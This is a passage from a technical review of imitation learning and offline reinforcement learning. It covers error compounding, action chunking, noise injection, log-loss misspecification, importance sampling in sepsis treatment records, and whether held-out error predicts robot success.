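Delayed policies make as many decisions as ordinary ones, so making fewer decisions can't explain their advantage. Lazzati and colleagues argue that an older observation comes from a time when the policy had drifted less. For smooth systems that do not magnify differences, they proved a worst-case multiplier of $(k+1)^{H/k}$ for policies with chunks or delays of $k$ steps, compared with $2^H$ for ordinary policies. With $H = 100$ steps and $k = 10$, that is about $10^{10}$ instead of $10^{30}$. Both are far too large to predict success rates, so the experiments are better evidence. Chunking's further advantage on the harder tasks seems to come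 from combining predictions based on observations of different ages.

On several Libero-90 tasks, the ordinary and chunked policies had about the same held-out error but very different success rates.

### Noise during demonstrations

Chunking can't prevent exponential error growth in a system that is unstable on its own, but different demonstrations can. In *noise injection*, the experimenter adds a random disturbance to each of the demonstrator's actions before the system carries it out, and records the action the demonstrator intended. The recordings then show how the demonstrator recovers from small deviations. Zhang and colleagues proved that this replaces the exponential growth with a factor proportional to the horizon, if the physics and the policies are smooth, the system is stable under the demonstrator, and the noise is small enough for the smoothness assumptions to be useful.

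The recorded actions must be free of noise. In HalfCheetah, training on the noisy actions was catastrophic, whereas training on the intended actions improved performance at the same noise levels.

Some demonstrations should also be recorded without noise. When a demonstrator tries to bring a system with many dimensions to rest at a target, constant noise almost always keeps it some distance away. A policy could therefore match every noisy recording perfectly and still act wrongly at the target. For this reason the theorem uses an even mix of clean and noisy demonstrations, although in HalfCheetah the proportion made little difference once there were enough noisy ones.

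With enough noise, policies trained this way performed about as well in HalfCheetah as those trained with DAgger, without anyone having to label the policy's own rollouts. The demonstrators were trained networks, so the experiment did not test whether people would tolerate having their actions disturbed. Zhang and colleagues caution that random noise may be undesirable in highly dexterous tasks.

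### When the model cannot match the demonstrator

Even when actions come from a list, the log-loss guarantee requires a model that can represent the demonstrator's policy. Lazzati and colleagues describe a task where people opening a drawer paused for several steps at the handle. The scene barely changes during the pause, so a policy based only on the current image can't account for how long it has waited. At best it can assign the same probabilities to waiting and moving throughout the pause. The policy's held-out error jumped at that point, where it also left the demonstrated path in rollouts. A set of models is *misspecified* when none of them matches the process that produced the data. A small language model trained to imitate a much larger one may have the same problem.

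Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, showed that log loss can then choose badly between the available models, and that the damage grows with the length of the sequence. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the demonstrator never acts randomly, and training must choose between two imperfect models:

- Model A is perfect on 99% of attempts. On the other 1%, it gives the demonstrator's action a probability of only 0.1 at every step.
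- Model B gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.98 at every step of every attempt.

Model A's average log loss is 0.023 per step and model B's is 0.020, so training picks B. If the models act by sampling from their probabilities, A reproduces the demonstrator's whole sequence on 99% of attempts and B on only 13%. Log loss penalises A's rare failure at all 100 steps, although a sequence can only go wrong once. (Always taking the most likely action would rescue B here, but not in general.)

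Rohatgi and colleagues measure this with the squared Hellinger distance between whole sequences, which is 0.01 for A and 0.64 for B. With unlimited data, the question is how large $C$ must be in

$$D^2(\text{chosen model}) \le C \cdot D^2(\text{best available model}).$$

For log loss, $C$ grows in proportion to $H$, even if no model gives any action a very low probability. The worst-case lost reward depends on the distance itself, so it grows roughly with $\sqrt{H}$, a factor of about 10 for 100 steps.

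The data contain enough information to avoid this. The *ρ-estimator* compares every candidate with every other on whole sequences and limits the influence of any one sequence. It would pick model A, and its $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $H$. But searching for the best candidate this way is impractical for large models.

Changing the per-step loss can't achieve the same result. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, $C$ must grow at least in proportion to $H$ for any method that trains on a sum of per-step losses. Their proof uses models with separate parameters for each step and a best available model whose error is extremely small, so the limit may be less severe in practice.

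Other fast algorithms might do better, but there is a limit. For a simplified kind of language model, and under a standard cryptographic assumption, no algorithm with a practical (polynomial) running time can make $C$ grow more slowly than every power of $H$ in the worst case. This rules out a constant $C$ but leaves $\sqrt{H}$ open. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, learning in blocks of $K$ tokens reduces $C$ to about $H/K$. For a sequence of 1,000 tokens, blocks of 10 would reduce $C$ from the order of 1,000 to the order of 100, but the computation required rises steeply with $K$.

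### What to know before reading a score

For continuous actions, the most useful fact is whether the system is stable under the learned policy. If it is, Simchowitz and colleagues' bound for smoothly varying rewards is

$$\text{lost reward} \le \frac{C}{1-\rho}\,(2 + L) \times \text{total action error},$$

where $C$ and $\rho$ are the stability constants from before, $L$ is the most the policy's action can change per unit change in the situation, and the total adds up the average errors at every step on the demonstrator's path. With $C = 1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $L = 1$, an average error of 0.001 over 100 steps costs at most 3 points of reward out of 100. Without stability, the same error could be harmless or ruinous. Stability under the demonstrator is no substitute, and checking the learned policy usually means disturbing it in a simulator, which already requires rollouts.

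If only recordings are available, how people collected them matters. Clean demonstrations may contain no examples of the deviations that the policy will amplify. A low error on a mix of clean and noise-disturbed demonstrations is much stronger evidence than a low error on clean ones alone, because when the conditions for noise injection hold, it limits how far rollouts can stray. For a chunked policy, the developer also needs to know how many actions it will carry out between observations, because that number can determine whether the same predictions succeed or fail.

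A developer using log loss needs to know whether the model has the capacity, memory and information to reproduce the demonstrator's choices. If it lacks any of these, a model with lower loss may complete fewer attempts than one with higher loss.

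## Offline reinforcement learning and logged medical decisions

Many logs record both what the person did and how it turned out. Hospital records, for instance, show which patients survived. *Offline reinforcement learning* (offline RL) trains a policy on a fixed set of records that include rewards, without letting the policy act during training. Cloning and offline RL can use the same recordings, but only cloning aims to agree with the demonstrator, so comparing them helps show how useful agreement is.

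### Learning from recorded rewards

Most offline RL methods estimate a value $Q(x,a)$, which is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $x$ and acting as well as possible from then on. Training starts from rough values and repeatedly replaces each one with

$$r(x,a) + \text{the average, over possible next situations } x', \text{ of } \max_{a'} Q(x',a'),$$

where $r(x,a)$ is the immediate reward. The finished policy picks the action with the highest value.

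This procedure can combine parts of different recordings. Suppose one recording goes from a maze's entrance to a junction and then into a dead end, while another starts elsewhere, passes the same junction and reaches the exit. The second recording raises the value of the junction, which raises the value of the first recording's early moves. The policy can then get from the entrance to the exit, although no recording shows the whole route.

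Taking the maximum of the estimated values is a weakness because it favours overestimates, which can be large for actions that hardly appear in the records. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem with records of sepsis, a severe infection that leads to organ failure. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the records contained evidence against treating them and none against leaving them untreated. *Conservative* methods reduce the problem by subtracting a penalty from the value of rarely recorded actions. Other methods only allow actions that are common enough in the data.

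### Critical states

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, studied whether offline RL can do better than cloning even when the recordings come from an expert. Part of their answer depends on how many steps really matter. They consider tasks with a total reward of at most 1, such as those an agent either completes or fails. A situation $x$ is *non-critical* if a large set of actions all satisfy

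$$\max_{a'} Q^*(x,a') - Q^*(x,a) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{H},$$

while every other action costs a larger amount, $\Delta(x)$. Here $Q^*$ is the true value of an action when the agent acts optimally afterwards, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. All other situations are critical. Dividing by $H$ means that an agent could take any of the good-enough actions at all $H$ steps and still lose no more than $\varepsilon$ in total.

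In a wide part of a maze, most directions eventually lead to the goal, but in a narrow passage only a few do. If the path runs along a cliff edge where any wrong step ends the attempt, every situation is critical.

The rarity condition is that no policy spends more than a share $p_c$ of its time in critical states. Kumar and colleagues set $p_c = 1/H$ in their corollary, or about one critical step per attempt. Under this and some further conditions, one kind of offline RL loses no more reward than cloning, up to constant factors, and they argue that it can lose less. The two methods do equally well at critical steps, but elsewhere offline RL can quickly converge on any action that the rewards show to be good enough, while cloning continues to fit how often the demonstrator chose each action.

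One of the further conditions is that the data must contain every action in every situation at least a minimum number of times, which a consistent expert's demonstrations never do. Kumar and colleagues also proved that if the recordings match the best policy's behaviour exactly, no offline method can improve on cloning's worst case by more than logarithmic factors. The losses then come from situations missing from the data, and the recorded rewards contain no information about those situations. Offline RL needs some variation to learn from, such as different starting positions or a demonstrator who sometimes errs.

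### Why averaging over steps hides failures

The reward a policy loses, compared with the best possible policy, is the sum of what its individual choices cost:

$$\text{lost reward} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(x_h,a') - Q^*(x_h,a_h)\right],$$

where the situations $x_h$ and actions $a_h$ come from the policy's own rollouts. Per-step agreement replaces each cost with 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. A mismatch that costs nothing therefore counts as much as one that ends the attempt.

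In the earlier 100-step task, if an agent goes from always getting the decisive step right to getting it wrong half the time, its agreement falls by only half a percentage point. With 10,000 test steps and agreement around 60%, the standard error is also about half a point, so a developer could easily miss the drop. A harmless change of style on the other 99 steps could also hide the drop completely.

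Weighting each mismatch by how much it reduces expected return would solve this, but that requires the optimal action-value function $Q^*$, which nobody knows for most real tasks. Offline RL can estimate $Q^*$, but the estimates are least reliable for actions that demonstrators rarely took, and those are the actions that matter for scoring a mismatch. It is simpler to score only the decisive moments, as Huang and colleagues did for robots.

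In *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021) trained a model on hourly intensive-care records of sepsis patients. The model's estimated values for the nine possible treatments were similar for survivors, but diverged as patients who later died got worse. They explain that a mistake can be corrected an hour later if the patient is stable, but may be irreversible if the patient is critical. The values are estimates, not measured treatment effects, but if they are roughly right, agreement with clinicians averaged over all hours mostly reflects decisions that made little difference.

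### Cloning and offline RL on the same recordings

Kumar and colleagues compared cloning with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a common offline RL method, on equal amounts of expert data. The table gives scores in per cent for a simulated robot arm, a simulated hand and a four-legged robot in a maze:

| Task | Demonstrator | Cloning | CQL, default | CQL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: open, grasp | Program | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 |
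| Arm: close, open, grasp | Program | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 |
| Arm: pick, place, open, grasp | Program | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 |
| Hand: hammer | Person | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 |
| Hand: pen | Person | 73.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 |
| Hand: door | Person | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 |
| Medium maze | Program | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 |
| Medium maze, varied starts | Program | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 |
| Large maze | Program | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

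CQL was tuned using only the recordings, while the results for cloning came from its best saved version, which gave cloning an advantage. Tuned CQL still did clearly better than cloning on the arm tasks, and Kumar and colleagues found the same across seven Atari games. Without tuning, CQL was usually no better than cloning and often worse.

The evidence is much weaker for human demonstrators. Tuned CQL was somewhat ahead of cloning on the hammer task, about level on the pen task and behind on the door task, with overlapping uncertainties. Both methods scored zero on a fourth hand task, moving an object. Cloning did best in small grid worlds where the recordings came from an optimal policy with the same starting positions as the test. When the starting positions differed, offline RL did much better than cloning.

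CQL had its largest advantage over cloning when it was trained on worse demonstrations. For the three arm tasks, Kumar and colleagues trained it on data from a noisy version of the scripted expert, including failed attempts. Its success rates were 92.4%, 90.3% and 85.7%, compared with 33.2%, 17.4% and 14.5% for cloning the same amount of clean expert data. CQL could learn from the rewards which mistakes in the noisy data mattered.

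Cloning also does poorly on records from agents of mixed ability. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, used logs from simulated robots that were still learning to move. Cloning scored 28, 52 and 43 on three tasks (100 is expert level), while CQL scored 45, 83 and 78. The results varied a lot between training runs.

### Held-out loss and reward

The comparison of methods does not show whether, among policies trained the same way, those that agree more with the recorded actions also earn more reward. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) tested this for a method between cloning and offline RL. The network learns to predict each recorded action from the situation and the outcome that followed. When it acts, the developer gives it a good outcome as the target. Because this is cloning with one extra input, its held-out loss measures per-step agreement.

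Emmons and colleagues used human demonstrations of tasks in a simulated kitchen. They first compared two training setups on three datasets. Lower held-out error was associated with better performance on all three, but the strength of the relationship varied so much that they don't consider the error a reliable way to choose settings. They then compared three combinations of network size and dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. The held-out errors were nearly identical, but the reward differed by a factor of up to 1.4.

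The same network can perform very differently depending on the target score it is given. In a walking task with data from a mediocre policy and an expert, one network scored about 70 with a target of 100 and about 105 with a target of 110. Its weights and held-out loss were the same in both cases. The loss didn't change because it is calculated from the outcomes in the recordings, not from the target the developer chooses later.

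When the data are of mixed quality, training on only the best attempts can also produce a better policy. On three movement tasks with a mixture of mediocre and expert data, cloning every attempt gave an average score of 71.7, while cloning only the 10% with the highest reward gave 104.3. But using rewards doesn't always help. On kitchen data where every demonstration completed all the tasks, ordinary cloning scored 65.0, while the best published result for CQL, which learns from rewards, was 43.8.

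Held-out error can also predict reward well. *Importance of Empirical Sample Complexity Analysis for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an experiment that varied the amount of training data for a simulated runner. For cloning and three offline RL methods, reward was generally highest where held-out error was lowest. More data probably improved both, as in Cowling's robot experiments, though Huang and colleagues' results show that this doesn't always happen.

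### Importance sampling

A hospital can't try out a treatment policy just to see how many patients survive. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates survival from records of what clinicians did. The standard method is *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment the new policy would have been likely to choose.

In an example with a single decision, clinicians give drug A to 80% of similar patients and drug B to 20%, and a new policy would always give B. Among 100 patients, 20 received B and 14 of those survived. A patient's weight is the new policy's probability of giving the treatment they received, divided by the clinicians' probability of giving it. That is $0/0.8 = 0$ for drug A and $1/0.2 = 5$ for drug B. The estimated survival rate under the new policy is $5 \times 14 / 100 = 70\%$, which is the survival rate among patients who received B.

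For a series of decisions, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step:

$$w = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_h \mid x_h)}{\beta(a_h \mid x_h)},$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\beta$ is the clinicians' policy. The estimate is the average of weight times outcome over all patients. With enough data it is correct on average, provided that the clinicians sometimes take every action the new policy would take and that the records include everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome.

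The difficulty is having enough data. If the new policy always makes a single recommendation, one mismatch makes the whole weight zero. The table gives the share of records that match throughout, assuming that matches are independent from step to step:

| Clinicians choose the recommended action | 5 steps | 13 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 7.8% | 0.13% | 0.004% |
| 90% of the time | 59% | 25% | 12% |
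| 99% of the time | 95% | 88% | 82% |

At 60% agreement per step, fewer than one patient in 10,000 still matches after 20 steps. Each patient who does has a weight of $1/0.6^{20}$, or about 27,000. In a dataset of 3,855 patients, the estimated survival rate would be 0% if nobody matched and about 700% if one patient matched and survived. A common variant divides by the total weight, which would reduce the 700% to 100%, but the estimate would still depend on one patient.

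Gottesman and colleagues had a test set of the same size, with treatment decisions every four hours and 25 combinations of fluids and *vasopressors* (drugs that raise blood pressure). On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. This is more than if matches were independent, because the matches were concentrated in short stays. Patients with a non-zero weight had an average of 3.7 decisions, compared with 13 for the whole group. They also tested a policy that always made the clinicians' most common choice, which gives the highest possible top-choice agreement, but only 167 patients had a non-zero weight under that policy.

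The patients who remain can also be unrepresentative. For a policy of never giving either treatment, the only usable records are from patients who received neither, and those patients were less ill to begin with. As a result, one of the estimators ranked this policy above the clinicians, the learned policy and random treatment. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that a policy of withholding treatment only from critical patients could also look excellent. Clinicians almost never do this, so most of the patients who died would have a weight close to zero.

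Agreement with clinicians helps show how well researchers can test a policy using the records. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to evaluate policies close to clinicians' practice and to check how many patients actually contribute to the estimate of a policy's outcomes. Higher agreement makes that estimate more trustworthy, whether the estimated outcomes are good or bad.

### The sepsis dose curves

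Because importance sampling was unreliable, some researchers used agreement more directly. They plotted mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the learned policy recommended. If mortality was lowest where the difference was zero, they took this as a sign that the policy was good.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) used the records of 17,898 patients to plot mortality against the difference between the policy's doses and the clinicians'. Among moderately ill patients, mortality was lowest where the doses matched and rose as the difference grew. Among the sickest patients, mortality was not lowest where the doses matched, and Raghu and colleagues advised against relying on the policy for this group.

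Gottesman and colleagues repeated the analysis with their own learned policy and found the same U-shaped curves. They then plotted the curves for two plainly bad policies, one that chose treatments at random and one that never treated anyone. These curves looked very similar to the learned policy's, and for vasopressors all three were indistinguishable.

Suppose the dose has no effect on survival. Half the patients are mildly ill and receive 1 unit, and 10% of them die. The other half are severely ill and receive 5 units, and 40% of them die. A policy of giving nothing differs from the dose received by 1 unit in the first group and 5 units in the second, so the plot has 10% mortality at a gap of 1 and 40% at a gap of 5. Mortality rises with the gap only because sicker patients receive more treatment, but the plot makes it look as though following the policy saves lives.

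The learned and random policies had similar curves because of how the researchers grouped doses. They divided non-zero doses into four groups with equal numbers of cases and used each group's median as the recommended dose. Most doses were small and a few were very large, so the lower three medians were close to zero on the scale of the plot. Recommending any of those three doses therefore looked almost the same as recommending no dose.

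### The AI Clinician dispute

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis*, developed it on 17,083 hospital admissions and tested it on another 79,073 from 128 hospitals. On a scale from −100 for death to 100 for survival, importance sampling gave a median value of 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the clinicians. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the AI Clinician's recommendations, and it rose as doses went further above or below them.

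Patients received close to the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time and close to the recommended fluid dose 36% of the time. The 58% is less informative than it seems because patients received vasopressors only 17% of the time, so at least 41 of the 58 percentage points must come from cases where clinicians gave no vasopressors and the system recommended none. A policy of never giving vasopressors would have agreed with the clinicians 83% of the time.

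Komorowski and colleagues evaluated a softened policy that took the recommended action 99% of the time and other actions 1% of the time, so that no patient's record would have an importance weight of zero. But if the 1% is spread evenly over the 24 other dose combinations, a single mismatch still cuts the policy's probability for that record more than 2,000-fold. The estimate would then depend mainly on patients whose treatment matched the recommendations at almost every step.

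Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) challenged the work in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, which examined the treatments suggested for individual patients. They observed that the zero-drug policy had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy in most of the models, and argued that whatever inflated this estimate also inflated the AI Clinician's. They also built their own model from 5,366 patients and used the case of one patient with very low blood pressure to illustrate questionable recommendations.

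The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the zero-drug estimate used only the healthiest patients, but denied that this affected the AI Clinician. They argued that a bias towards untreated patients would have led the system to recommend no treatment, whereas it recommended vasopressors more often than clinicians gave them. They had also restricted it to fairly common choices, and in 513 of its 750 patient states, more than 5% of the recorded treatments matched its recommendation. They objected that the replication used a different model and included only patients who had received both treatments, and that one patient's case proves little. They added that the AI Clinician was a research system, far from ready for clinical use, and needed prospective trials.

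The reply is persuasive about the replication and the single patient, but less so about importance sampling. The developers' explanation of the zero-drug result means that their estimator can rank an obviously bad policy above the clinicians because of which patients it keeps. The AI Clinician recommended different treatments, so its estimated value doesn't come from that same selection of patients. But the estimate still depends on the patients who happened to receive what it recommended, and they may have differed from the rest in ways the records don't show. The dispute shows that this evidence couldn't settle whether the AI Clinician was better or worse than the clinicians.

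### Agreement with clinicians in recent work

Researchers still relate agreement to outcomes, now with better controls. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, trained policies on 25,370 intensive-care stays, using rewards derived from doctors' discharge summaries. They measured how far each patient's treatment was from a policy's recommendations. After adjusting for age, other illnesses and several measures of initial severity, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in distance from their policy was associated with about 62% higher odds of death. The figure was similar for policies trained with a reward for survival.

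Unlike in Gottesman and colleagues' plots, a random policy showed only weak or inconsistent associations, which suggests that the adjustment removed part of the problem. Tan and colleagues did not include a no-treatment policy, which would have been a more useful check. Patients whose treatment was further from the policy also received more fluids and vasopressors, so the distance may partly measure how much treatment a patient needed. Adjusting for severity at the start doesn't account for patients who got worse later. Tan and colleagues describe the results as associations, not as effects of following the policy.

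Wanjari reports how often a new offline RL method agreed with clinicians' sepsis decisions. It agreed on 64.2% of all decisions, compared with 68.7% for the standard method it extends. On the last few decisions of each stay, it agreed on 86.4%, compared with 75.0% for the standard method. Wanjari puts more emphasis on the second comparison, arguing that there are many ways to keep a stable patient stable but the final decisions are critical. This is a rough way to give critical states more weight, and it makes the new method look better than the standard one.

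It also assumes that the clinicians' final decisions are good ones to copy. That is plausible for patients who recovered, but for patients who died, a high score means agreeing with the decisions made just before death. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that their model nearly always recommended vasopressors close to death, whereas clinicians gave them only about 40% of the time and less often in the last ten hours. They suggest that some families had decided to stop life-prolonging treatment, a decision the data did not record. A policy that agreed with those clinicians would have learned to withhold treatment from dying patients without knowing what their families had decided.

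## Robots: held-out error and success in real trials

Researchers can usually run a robot arm's policy and see whether it works, so they can compare held-out error directly with success, which they can't do with hospital records.

### Cowling's experiment

In Cowling's ball-and-basket task, the green target ball lay near two red ones that the arm had to ignore. One operator recorded 225 demonstrations by moving a second arm, whose movements the robot copied. Cowling set 25 aside for scoring and drew nested training sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 from the rest, so all models with the same amount of data learned from the same demonstrations.

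The study covers four types of policy. ACT and Diffusion Policy learn the task from scratch. SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ are *vision-language-action models*, which take a written instruction and camera images as input and have already learned from recordings of many other robot tasks. For each policy type and amount of data, Cowling trained several models with different *seeds*, the numbers that set the random choices during training. The 82 models made 930 attempts from ten fixed ball layouts.

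Robots generally succeeded more often when trained on more demonstrations. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), an earlier paper on the same trials, Cowling reports that ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts with 12 demonstrations and 35 of 40 with 200. Over the same range, $\pi_{0.5}$ went from 16 of 40 to 29 of 40.

### Models of the same type

Within each type, the link between lower held-out error and higher success may only reflect the amount of data, because the error fell almost in step with the number of demonstrations, which a developer knows without scoring anything. Cowling therefore worked out what correlation the amount of data would produce by itself, by simulating results in which all models of one type with the same amount of data had the same chance of success. The table gives rank correlations between error and success, where −1 is ideal:

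| Policy | Models | Observed | Expected from amount of data alone | Among models trained on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 20 | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 15 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | 20 | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, edited recordings | 10 | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, original recordings | 10 | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The observed correlations are all close to those the amount of data would produce, and none in the last column differs reliably from zero.

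Error may still matter. Extra demonstrations may raise success by making the predictions more accurate, which would produce the same table. Models trained on the same data also had very similar errors, and ten attempts per model are too few to detect small differences in success. Still, error didn't help in choosing between such models, even when they behaved very differently. Four SmolVLA models trained on the same 200 demonstrations differed in error by about 1%, but their arms started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten attempts.

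### Models of different types

At 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success across the five rows of the table was +0.90, so policies with higher error tended to succeed more often. ACT had the highest error and the highest success rate. Diffusion Policy trained on the original recordings had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts across all amounts of data.

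The rank correlation of +0.90 is weak evidence by itself. ACT carries out 100 steps before taking a new observation, while Diffusion Policy carries out 24. The error covers all of those steps, and predictions get worse further into the future, so ACT's error was bound to be higher. With only five policies, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would also arise by chance about 8% of the time. The 3 successes in 110 attempts are much stronger evidence.

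### Arms that never started

In 106 of those 110 attempts, the arm never left its rest position. SmolVLA's arm failed to start in 94 of 200 attempts, while ACT and $\pi_{0.5}$ always started. The motors were working, but the policies commanded the arm to stay roughly where it was.

Each demonstration begins with a few seconds before the operator moves. The recorded action then is to stay still, so a policy that stays still scores well. Because the recording continues whatever the policy predicts, a policy that predicts movement only once the arm is already moving might be wrong on just a handful of about 500 frames. But in a rollout, staying still produces an almost identical camera image, so the policy stays still again until time runs out. The operator always starts eventually, so no demonstration shows an arm that has waited too long. Unlike the failures in the theory of unstable systems,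 this one doesn't require any deviation to grow. Driving models can get stuck at a standstill in a similar way.

Cowling tested this explanation by cutting the still period, typically 2.8 seconds, from the start of every demonstration and retraining Diffusion Policy. Failures to start fell from 106 of 110 attempts to 15 of 150, and successes rose from 3 of 110 to 49 of 150. Held-out error, however, was slightly worse after the cut, though the two errors aren't strictly comparable because the edited and original held-out recordings contain different frames. Because the two sets of trials took place on different days, Cowling also retrained one model on the original recordings and tested it alongside the new ones, and it failed to start in 9 of 10 attempts.

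The still period only partly explains the failures to start. Two other Diffusion Policy models, trained on the original recordings but using weights averaged over the course of training, started in 12 of 20 attempts. The room was also darker during the trials than during the demonstrations. When Cowling turned up the lights, five Diffusion Policy models went from starting in 2 of 50 attempts to 16 of 50. Held-out recordings made in the original light can't reveal this sensitivity to lighting.

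Held-out error was more closely related to success after the arm started than to whether it started. For SmolVLA, its rank correlation was only −0.18 with how often the arm started, but −0.81 with success among the attempts that did start. SmolVLA can be fairly compared with $\pi_{0.5}$ because both carry out 50 steps at a time. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were 4.98 and 5.11, and they succeeded in 71% and 73% of the attempts in which the arm started, but in 38% and 73% of all attempts. However, the −0.81 comes from models trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations, so it may again mostly reflect the amount of data.

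As an easy test for this failure, Cowling proposes showing a policy the opening frames of held-out demonstrations and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. It is still unknown whether the result would match how often the arm starts in real trials.

### When loss rises and action error falls

So far, "error" has meant the distance between the actions a policy outputs and the recorded ones, but the training loss of some policies measures something else. To train Diffusion Policy, developers add random noise to a recorded action sequence and have the network predict the noise. The loss averages how far off these predictions are over many noise levels, from slight to overwhelming. SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ use *flow matching*, a related method in which the network predicts the direction from a noisy sequence back to the clean one. All three policies generate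 actions by starting with pure noise and removing it.

During training, held-out loss on the original recordings rose to 3.5–5.1 times its value at the first saved version for Diffusion Policy, and to 2.0–2.9 times for SmolVLA. But with 200 demonstrations, action error fell over the same period, by 29% for Diffusion Policy and 12% for SmolVLA. Cowling attributes this to the networks gradually memorising the training actions and pulling every noisy input towards one of them.

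An example with invented numbers shows how this can raise the loss. Suppose the recorded joint angle in a held-out frame is 50°, and the closest training example has 52°. The policy outputs 56° early in training and 52° later, so its action error falls from 6° to 2°. Now add a small amount of noise to the correct angle, with a standard deviation of 0.5°. If error is measured in standard deviations of the noise, a network that predicts no noise has an average squared error of 1. A network that has memorised 52° treats the 2° difference as noise, which is four standard deviations, so its squared error is 16. The loss includes many such cases, but the policy never faces them when it acts, because it is never given a nearly correct angle to denoise.

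Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended every Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA run at its first saved version, a tenth of the way through training. Action error was up to 41% higher at that point than at the end. Cowling recommends using action error to decide when to stop. The real trials used only final versions, so they did not test that advice.

### Results from other studies

Cowling's evidence comes from one task, one robot arm and one author at the company fysical.ai. The operator who scored the attempts knew which model was running, though a later check against joint and camera recordings contradicted only 27 of 1,340 scores. Studies by other groups are therefore important.

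In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) used the same type of arm to move a chess king between named squares. They evaluated $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation with 1,000 attempts per model, which reduces the uncertainty to about 3 percentage points. For the policy trained on 100 demonstrations, held-out loss was lowest after about 2,000 training updates, but at that point none of its attempts succeeded. The loss then more than doubled while its success rate rose to 10%.

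Action error fell throughout training but barely differed between models trained on different amounts of data. After about 79,000 updates, it was 22 to 24 mm for all five training sets, which ranged from 100 to 10,000 demonstrations, while success ranged from 8% to 48%. The comparison is slightly uneven because Kripner and Straka measured success after a final phase with a falling learning rate, but measured error without that phase. Their demonstrator was a program that varied its speed and path at random, which may have kept the error from falling below a certain level however good the policy was.

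Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues found the same problem earlier in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), often called the robomimic study. They saved many versions of each policy during training and ran each version 50 times in simulation. In a task that required placing a square nut on a rod, the best version of one policy succeeded 84.0% of the time, but the version with the lowest held-out loss succeeded only 7.3% of the time. Picking the best of many noisy results exaggerates the top score, but the final version, which was not picked this way, still succeeded 74.0% of the time. Holding out 30% of the demonstrations instead of 10% did not help. These results come from simulation, although Cowling cites them as coming from a real robot.

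*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) used real trials to compare six general-purpose policies on three tasks. It also tested how well two substitutes for real trials, held-out error and a simulator called SIMPLER, ranked the policies. For each policy, the researchers found the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy that the substitute ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averaged these differences. A perfect ranking scores 0. Held-out error scored 0.375, so a policy's worst misranking involved, on average, a real difference of 37.5 percentage points. SIMPLER scored 0.056. Its correlation with real success was 0.924, compared with 0.308 for the ranking by held-out error.

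In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with six general-purpose policies, most of which were not in the earlier one. They found that, on average, lower held-out error went with less success in real trials.

### Scoring the critical segments

Huang and colleagues scored only the critical segments of a task. They used a vision-language model to mark the parts of each held-out demonstration where the robot handles an object, needs precision near a target, or does something visibly difficult or risky. Their score also smooths the predictions as the robot's controller would and allows for small differences in timing.

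Across the 27 simulated policies, restricting the score to critical segments accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in rank correlation, and the other adjustments accounted for the rest. The policy with the lowest ordinary error had a success rate 42.5 percentage points below that of the best policy, which the full method selected. Shifting the marked segments by up to 40% of their length made little difference, so they didn't have to be exact.

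Huang and colleagues also tested the score on a real arm with four tasks. It ranked the policies perfectly or almost perfectly in three of four tests on pouring water and arranging a computer mouse. The rankings were less accurate for folding a towel and unplugging a cable, and in one of the unplugging tests lower error was associated with worse performance. For those two tasks, different people recorded the training data and the held-out demonstrations, so the score could penalize a policy for having learned a different person's style. Each test compared only four policies, so even a perfect ranking is modest evidence.

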